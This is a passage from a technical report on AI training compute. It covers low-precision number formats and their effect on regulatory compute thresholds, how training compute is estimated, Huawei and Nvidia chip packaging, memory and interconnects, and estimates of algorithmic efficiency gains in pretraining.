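| 30 billion, 3 billion active (2026) | 2 × 10^22 | Under 0.81% | A full BF16 run |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 6.6 × 10^24 | Under 0.4% | Short BF16 branches |

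Nvidia measured the last row differently, so the result is less certain to be good news for large models than it looks. Nvidia took copies of the partly trained Ultra model at three points, switched them to BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared them with the original. It didn't train Ultra in BF16 from the start, and a model trained that way might have been further ahead.

Closing a small gap in loss can take many more operations. In the MXFP4 comparison, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens, and therefore 36% more operations. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more operations, and closing a gap of 1.5% would take nearly 60% more. These figures are rough extrapolations from one 8-billion-parameter model, but even the larger one is small compared with the tenfold difference between the EU's and California's thresholds.

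Researchers have also looked for scaling laws, here meaning formulas that predict loss from model size, the amount of data and precision. Agrusa and colleagues summarise a 2025 method named Quartet, which treats rounding error in the forward pass as a loss of parameter efficiency, as if the model were smaller, and bias in the backward pass as a loss of data efficiency, as if the model had trained on less text. If both efficiencies were 90%, a figure invented for illustration, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be worth about 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full precision, while its legal count would stay at 10^26. In terms of the effective-compute identity, a shorter format raises peak speed a lot and lowers algorithmic gain a little. The size of the second effect for frontier models remains unclear, and Nvidia's report leaves the scaling laws for NVFP4 and MXFP4 to future studies.

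### Where low precision breaks

None of Nvidia's models used 4-bit arithmetic throughout. Nvidia used a longer format for about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, and for the attention components and the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers. The optimizer, which updates the parameters, kept its main copy of them in FP32 because each update is tiny compared with the parameter it changes. In a short format, rounding would erase the updates and the model would stop learning.

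Skipping these precautions can make a training run fail late and with little warning. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training diverged (the loss climbed instead of falling) after 300 billion tokens. Their ranking of methods also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often performed better early on. A developer therefore can't rely on a short test to choose a 4-bit method for a long run.

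NVFP4 also rounds very small gradients to zero. By the end of training, 7% of *Nemotron 3 Super*'s parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 at the same stage, and the number returned to normal when Nvidia switched back to BF16. The harm seems limited, because moving Super to an 8-bit format late in training improved the loss but not the benchmark scores. Nvidia therefore stayed with NVFP4.

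Ultra's training diverged twice, and 4-bit arithmetic does not seem to have been responsible either time. The loss first shot up about 8 trillion tokens in, after engineers began summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to send less data between chips. Part of the training signal had a weight of only 0.05, which made its contribution too small to register beside the rest in a format with 7 mantissa bits. Engineers fixed the problem by returning to an earlier copy of the model and to FP32. The second divergence came around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, and Nvidia never found the cause. It restarted from 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and cut the run to 20 trillion.

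There is less evidence on post-training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, found that reinforcement learning with NVFP4 training and FP8 answer generation came within 2% of BF16. The evidence is stronger for finished models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares Nvidia's BF16 model with the NVFP4 version it released. Both scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and most other scores differed by less than two points in either direction.

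### The speedup in practice

On paper, a B200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, but a training run gains less. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole run is at most 2.8 times as fast, before counting communication between chips.

The one measured figure is much lower. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives an end-to-end speedup of about 20% for NVFP4 over BF16. That is what a fourfold speedup of only 22% of the running time would produce. Larger models probably gain more, because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with 40% utilisation in BF16, the possibilities are far apart:

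| Assumption | B200s needed |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 14,300 |
| NVFP4, 20% faster as in Dory | 11,900 |
| NVFP4, with 15% of the arithmetic in BF16 | 5,200 |
| NVFP4, full fourfold speedup | 3,600 |

FP8 is a more modest step, which at best halves the number of chips.

### How fast new formats spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that some developers adopted FP16 and BF16 within two years, and that each format reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later. Epoch could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and many recent high-profile developers disclose too little to classify. Early adopters also tended to be near the frontier, often in the top tenth for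 compute that year, so the models regulators care about most may adopt new formats sooner than average.

Practice in 2026 fits the early part of this curve. Nvidia introduced NVFP4 in 2025 and had trained Ultra with it by June 2026. That is quick, but Nvidia sells the chips and so has a strong incentive to adopt the format first. Its success shows that the method works at that scale, but is little evidence of how many others have switched.

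Whether FP8 has become the default is less clear. Nvidia already described FP8 training as "widely adopted" in its 2025 report, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used it for its V3 model. However, the H100 has supported FP8 since 2022. If FP8 became the default in 2028, the transition would have taken six years from hardware support, longer than the earlier ones. Outsiders still can't tell which format some leading companies use.

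### Counting operations from the outside

This uncertainty matters when people estimate a model's training compute from its hardware. In a reply on backslashN's forum thread about Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov explained an earlier guess that Anthropic had trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After learning that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, Nesov guessed instead that the run used BF16 and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. Halving the number of chips halves the estimate, and switching from FP8 to BF16 halves it again, to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

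Both numbers are guesses, but they show how much the format matters. The same 25,000 chips running for the same time would perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16 and up to 1.5 × 10^26 in FP8. California's threshold of 10^26 lies between the two, so a cloud company that knew only the chip-hours could not tell whether its customer had crossed it. The range is wider on newer chips. Peak speed in FP4 is 4 times that in BF16 on the B200 and nearly 9 times on Rubin.

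A developer can calculate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives the same answer in any number format. In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues conclude that format matters only for hardware-based estimates, which should use the peak speed for the format of each training phase. Dory's developers, for instance, switched from NVFP4 to BF16 after about 4.5 trillion of 6 trillion tokens, so using one peak speed for the whole run would be wrong. Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference close to a factor of 2 or 4 would suggest that someone had used the peak speed for the wrong format.

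The European Commission guidance accepts either method. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, estimates must be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that used the BF16 speed for an FP8 run would fall far outside the allowed margin. The laws themselves don't weight operations by the length of the numbers involved. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, and California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". This difference could matter if developers trained mainly with integers, since those operations would count in California but arguably not in the EU. Rubin's sharply reduced integer speed makes such training unlikely for now.

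Erben and colleagues suggest bringing precision back into the count for BitNet, an experimental design that stores parameters in about one bit each and replaces most multiplications with additions. They propose that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. But they get this figure by dividing 6 by a 38-fold saving in energy, and saving energy doesn't reduce the number of operations by the same factor. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would only reduce the 6 to 3. If a regulator adopted 0.16, a BitNet model trained on the same amount of data could be about 38 times as large before it reached the threshold. Their broader recommendation, to count the operations the chips perform, is much safer.

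### The 10^20 cluster trigger

Format has a much bigger effect on rules that measure speed. Besides its threshold for models, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters. It covered machines in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. It did not specify a format. Dividing 10^20 by each chip's peak speed without sparsity gives the number of chips that would have reached the limit:

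| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | Not supported |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

The phrase "theoretical maximum" points to the fastest format that a chip supports, and "for training AI" limits this to formats that developers can train in. When Biden signed the order in 2023, 4-bit training at scale was still a research problem. Nvidia has since shown that it works. On this reading, a cluster of 11,000 B200s would now reach the limit, compared with 44,000 if performance is measured at 16-bit precision. Had the order stayed in force, it would have come to cover more clusters with no change to its text or to their hardware.

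The trigger also does not treat similar clusters alike. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the 51,000 H100s that reach the limit at 8 bits would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The 11,000 B200s, which have the same theoretical maximum, would take about 116 days in BF16, or perhaps 97 with the speedup measured for Dory. A new version of the trigger could avoid most of this problem by specifying a number format. Multiplying speed by bit length, as US export controls do, would cancel the effect for the B200 but not for Rubin, whose 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed.

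## Packaging, memory and links between chips

A chip reaches its rated speed only when its arithmetic units never wait for data. They often wait, because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory or from other chips. Engineers reduce the waiting by placing memory closer to the processor, joining several dies in one package and linking many packages with fast connections.

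Improvements in packaging, memory and links between chips work with existing transistors, so a company without access to the newest process nodes can use them too. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has built a system with more total computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. But it needs more than twice as much silicon for the same speed, and a lot more memory and power, all of which Huawei has to obtain.

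### Operations per byte

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether memory or arithmetic limits a task's speed. They count the operations the task performs for each byte it moves from memory, and compare this with the number the chip can perform in the time its memory delivers one byte. If the task's number is lower, memory is the limit and the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

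An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The chip therefore performs 295 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte.

Generating text for one user takes about 1 operation per byte read from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every active parameter. Each 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes and requires 2 operations. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore fills 60 billion bytes. The H100's memory can deliver them about 56 times a second, which limits the model to about 56 tokens per second, though the chip's arithmetic units could handle about 16,500.

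Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In theory, the two limits would meet at 295 users. But the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache, which the chip has to read again for every new token. Users with different conversations can't share this cache. AI agents add to this reading because their long tasks build up long histories. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations also strain memory capacity, and that operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory.

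Training processes thousands of tokens at once. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations, while reading both and writing the result moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits. The ratio is n/3 operations per byte, which for n = 4,096 is 1,365, more than four times the ratio needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits the large multiplications in training, although chips in a large cluster also lose time waiting for each other.

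Reading a user's prompt resembles training, because all of its tokens are available at the start. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, measured both kinds of work on Huawei's Ascend 910C, running DeepSeek-R1. That model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. The throughput figures imply the following use of a chip whose peak is about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

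| Task | Tokens per second per chip | Share of peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 6,688 | 33% |
| Generating text, under 50 milliseconds per token | 1,943 | 10% |
| Generating text, under 15 milliseconds per token | 538 | 3% |

These shares leave out some of the arithmetic for long conversations, but the differences are large. They also limit how much each task can gain from better memory and links. A training run at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5, while text generation at 10% could gain up to a factor of 10.

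The low figures matter when estimating training compute from chip-hours. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, and assuming the same utilisation for that part as for pretraining could overstate the number of operations several times.

### Several dies in one package

Chipmakers join dies together because a single die can't be larger than about 858 mm². In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and usually no transistors. Thousands of short wires connect the dies, so data moves between them much faster than across a circuit board. Blackwell has two large compute dies and eight memory stacks on one interposer. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans packages of 5.5 times the single-die limit in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, although memory takes up part of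 that area.

Joining dies also lets a designer use smaller ones, which are more likely to be free of defects. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the share of working dies from about 18% to 35%. However, joining dies makes the package more complicated, and one failed connection can waste several good dies and the memory beside them.

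### Memory beside the processor, and on top of it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits next to the processor on the interposer. Stacking fits more memory into a small area, and the interposer has room for the very wide connection that carries the data. Each new generation widens or speeds up that connection. Bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on Nvidia's H100 to 8 on the B200 and 22 on Rubin.

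Better memory can make a chip more useful without changing its rated speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, so it can generate text up to 43% faster. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth and the 950DT has 4, so the 950DT can generate text up to 2.5 times as fast. Any measure based on operations per second gives the two versions the same score.

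Huawei had little choice about this split because China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could not yet make much HBM at the start of 2026. Huawei therefore seems to have given the PR a slower but more plentiful type of memory and intended the chip for reading prompts, where bandwidth matters less.

HBM connects to the processor through the edges of the compute die, which limits data transfer as dies grow. Doubling a die's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for data. Memory stacked directly on the processor could connect across the whole face of the die. The layers inside an HBM stack connect through small bumps of solder. Hybrid bonding instead joins copper pads directly, which fits many more connections into the same area. YMTC, a Chinese manufacturer, already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips, and Epoch AI found that US export controls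 leave out much of the equipment for bonding two layers.

Manufacturers can bond logic to logic in the same way. Huawei calls its version LogicFolding and introduced it in a 2026 phone chip. The company reports that the chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Stacking logic is much harder for AI chips because their dies are larger, so two stacked dies are less likely to both work, and because they give off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Huawei plans its first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding for 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process.

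### Links across a rack

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so several chips have to share the work and constantly exchange results. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to read, but each token's data has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back.

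Older servers join eight GPUs with fast links. To generate text with its R1 model, DeepSeek grouped 18 such servers and connected them through a slower network. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell GPUs with fast links, and each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others while all are transmitting. The rate falls to about 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks. Each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second, less than half as much as Nvidia's, but it can reach more than five times as many chips at that rate. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is within 3% of bandwidth inside one. This lets the system spread DeepSeek-R1's experts across 320 compute dies, one per die. The distances are too long for copper cable, so the system depends on optical modules, 6,912 of them according to Forrester's *Huawei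 Just Raised The Stakes*.

Huawei's next system is meant to join 8,192 chips, with an advertised bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second per chip. This is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and it may overstate how fast data reaches distant chips, because that data has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how congested they get.

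### Why capacity grew faster than FLOP/s

Two estimates that Epoch AI published in autumn 2026 seem to conflict on how fast AI hardware is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

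The two estimates differ partly because the first measures new sales and the second measures everything sold to date. Li also gives a fairer comparison, in which the total 8-bit speed of all those chips grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The remaining factor of about 1.8 is capacity that a count of operations per second does not measure.

That factor is an average over old and new chips. If the old chips' capacity did not change, the chips added during the year supplied about 2.25 times as much agent capacity per unit of rated speed as those already installed. Higher memory bandwidth is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because from the H100 to the B200 it grew only slightly more than 8-bit speed (2.4-fold versus 2.3-fold). Larger groups of linked chips probably account for much of the rest. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, includes both memory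 and communication between chips in the index behind the estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, much closer to the growth in agent capacity than to the growth in operations per second. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's usual unit, from peak 8-bit speed alone, so the unit leaves out memory and links between chips.

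Replacing FLOP/s with another single number would be difficult because the best balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity depends on the work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) found that this balance varies substantially between kinds of AI agent, such as a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed, rather than relying on specifications. The results also depend on software, which can matter more than the chip. On one Nvidia rack, at the same speed for each user, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one software package and 9,228 with another.

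Like other hardware gains, better memory and links don't change the number of operations in a training run. Their larger effect is on how many copies of a finished model a company can run, which training-compute thresholds don't cover.

### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

Huawei's 910C is a direct test of whether packaging can make up for older lithography. Its peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second implies about 750 trillion at 16 bits, or 76% of an H100. Huawei used two dies with a total area of about 1,330 mm², where Nvidia used one of 814 mm², so the 910C delivers a little less than half as much performance per square millimetre. It has more memory than the H100, at 128 gigabytes against 80, and almost the same memory bandwidth.

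The comparison of whole systems below multiplies figures for single chips by the number of chips, using the B200 for Nvidia's rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (Blackwell) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Area of compute dies (m²) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 290 | 162 | 1.8 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
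| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |

CloudMatrix has the higher total on every measure, but it uses 4.3 times as much silicon to reach 1.8 times the speed, or about 2.4 times as much silicon per unit of speed. It also uses more than five times as many HBM stacks.

Power is harder to compare, so this estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate a CloudMatrix would need about 600 kilowatts. Nvidia's 72 chips are rated at 72 kilowatts in total. Even if the rest of Nvidia's rack needed another 72 kilowatts, CloudMatrix would use about four times the power for 1.8 times the speed. The Horinger figures are estimates, based partly on satellite images, and the site also contains some older chips.

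China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei may be able to accept that ratio, but the gap in scale may be harder to overcome. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Zuo and colleagues report that CloudMatrix reached 1,943 tokens per second per chip, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for the same model on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Huawei's comes from its own benchmark and DeepSeek's is an average over its deployment. Still, a chip with three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed can perform about as well on a task that depends mostly on memory.

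The evidence on training is more mixed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan did so, Chinese hardware can now support large training runs, though it is unknown how many extra chips or how much extra time they require.

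Huawei's newer chips have not closed the gap. With its smaller dies, the Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100 of 2022. At 4 bits it reaches 2,000 trillion, against 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain by late 2028. SMIC's process will probably improve transistor density by only about 20% in that time, so the remaining gain of more than a factor of 3 would have to come mostly from larger dies or more of them in each package. If Huawei succeeds, the Ascend 970 will come close to the peak speed of the B200, four years after the B200 arrived.

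Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) mentions the new schedule but still considers it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. Nvidia can also use bigger packages and stacked dies, and its transistors are already about twice as dense as Huawei's.

### The claim for stacked 14 nm chips

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, made a bolder case for packaging in a November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. He said that 14 nm logic combined with 18 nm memory could achieve performance "comparable to" Nvidia's 4 nm chips. The design would use hybrid bonding to join memory and logic, and would process data close to where it is stored. Wei claimed that it would use 85% less energy than a conventional system and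 cost 57% as much, but he gave no measurements. Tom's Hardware calls the design hypothetical and found no evidence that it exists.

3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the only performance figure in the coverage, 120 trillion operations per second. That is an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed, which seems to rule out the claim that the chips can rival Nvidia's.

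The claim is more plausible for text generation, though. At 1,850 tokens per second and 74 billion operations per token, each of DeepSeek's H800s performed about 137 trillion useful operations per second. The rest of its arithmetic capacity was idle because data didn't arrive fast enough. A chip with a peak of 120 trillion operations per second could come close to that rate if stacked memory kept it almost fully busy, which would be very hard to engineer but wouldn't break any physical limit.

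In training, by contrast, an H100 at 40% utilisation delivers about 400 trillion operations per second, so a chip with a peak of 120 trillion would do less than a third as much even at perfect efficiency. A developer would need more than three times as many chips, each with its own bonded memory.

The supply of such chips is also subject to foreign restrictions. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China using “chip stacking” to reach performance of embargoed Nvidia GPUs* points out that US controls on manufacturing cover logic at 14 nm and below and memory at 18 nm and below. The controls therefore apply to both parts of the design.

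### Wafers, memory and packaging plants

Good packaging makes each package more powerful by fitting more silicon and memory into it, but total computing power still depends on how much of both the factories can supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

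HBM is the immediate constraint on Huawei's chip output. About half of Huawei's chips for 2026 are 950PRs, which don't use it. Epoch AI expects another 430,000 chips to use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US controls took effect or obtained through smuggling. The stockpile should run out during the year. Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 chips. With domestic HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

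More memory alone will not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to about 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. By then Huawei's weaker processors will have cancelled out most of the gain from memory, and the limits of SMIC's process will matter more.

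The gap is smaller for work that depends on bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output from domestic HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Chip controls therefore probably restrict China's ability to train models more than its ability to run them, although both gaps are very large.

Companies with full access to TSMC still face shortages of packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production. They could have outbid makers of phones and other devices for more processor wafers, but would have had little capacity to package them and little memory to put beside them. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. HBM has remained in short supply, and its price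 jumped in early 2026. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reportedly considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, instead of the terabyte it originally planned.

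## Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining

Better algorithms and better data, unlike better hardware, reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given quality. Researchers' central estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to 16-fold. The compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fall to 10^25 FLOP in about five years at the low end of that range and about ten months at the high end.

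### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the compute-equivalent gain is f. This is the algorithmic gain in the effective-compute identity. Earlier studies mostly gave each improvement a single value of f. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as f(C) because it can depend on the size of the training run.

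The efficiency gain, f, grows with scale whenever the new method benefits more from extra compute. A model's loss usually falls towards a floor as compute grows. Suppose the old method's distance from that floor shrinks in proportion to C^−a and the new method's in proportion to C^−b. At equal loss, f then grows as C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. With invented values of a = 0.06 and b = 0.10, f grows as C^0.4, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.5 times as large. If a and b are equal, f is the same at every scale and a small experiment can measure it.

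### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models whose developers had reported how well they predicted standard collections of text, and started from a known scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that the effective value of each parameter and each token grows exponentially at a steady rate, and estimated the two rates from the data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the sum of these rates is the growth rate of effective compute.

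"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Compounded from 2012 to 2023, this is an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Growth in compute still contributed more than algorithms did to the overall improvement in language models.

Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that the method treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Some have better algorithms and data than others, and if they also have more compute, the statistics can't cleanly separate the two causes. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Anson Ho, who co-led the original study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the growth rate could be as much as nine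 times slower. That would be a much larger correction, leaving only about threefold progress over the whole period, compared with 2,200-fold if the total is divided by ten.

### Looking for the gain by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain one improvement at a time. They ran ablations on a small Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. In each ablation, they swapped one component for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included how the model tracks word order, the normalization that keeps its internal values in a workable range, and the optimizer.

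Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with a Transformer, predicts a total gain of a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, they measured a factor of only 7.9. Improvements overlap, probably because several of them fix the same problem, so multiplying published gains will tend to exaggerate progress. Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total came to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

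Researchers trained models of various sizes using two designs, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer, which processes a whole passage at once. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. By contrast, a Transformer with four components reverted to older versions improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the newer components gave about the same benefit at every size.

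The benefit of a second change, in how developers split compute between model size and training data, also depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law implying that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but more as the compute budget grows.

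Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything that does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate is a factor of 6.5, but there is no gap if Whitfill's objection lowers that estimate by a factor of ten.

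The main weakness is that the 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the data. None of the models in these scaling runs had more than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Over five orders of magnitude, a gain that grows with compute as C^0.4 increases 100-fold, while one that grows as C^0.3 increases only 32-fold. An earlier version of the paper had a yearly gain of 2.23 instead of 2.1, and the revision roughly halves the total over eleven years. Few people have tuned large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain is more robust, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling rates by 25% either way.

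If this analysis is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions comes from two old ones, whose benefits grow as developers spend more on compute. Developers with small budgets therefore gained less from the same discoveries. Nearly three-quarters of the measured gain came from replacing LSTMs, which has already happened, so it is a poor guide to the next few years unless someone finds a design that brings a similarly large improvement.

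Whether measured efficiency grows at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of 2. A law that lowered its threshold every year in line with "algorithmic progress" would therefore need to specify the baseline. An LSTM would be a poor choice because developers no longer use LSTMs for frontier language models.

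### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss depends on the text used to test the model, so it is a poor measure of gains from better training data. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, are closer to what regulators care about, but most become too easy within a few years. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score rises with the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. Because other models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, GPT-5 can be compared with a much older model even if the two have no tests in common.

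The next step relates capability to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The study estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's rise without better algorithms or data, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the central estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain per year.

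The uncertainty is very large because k sits in the denominator of an exponent:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
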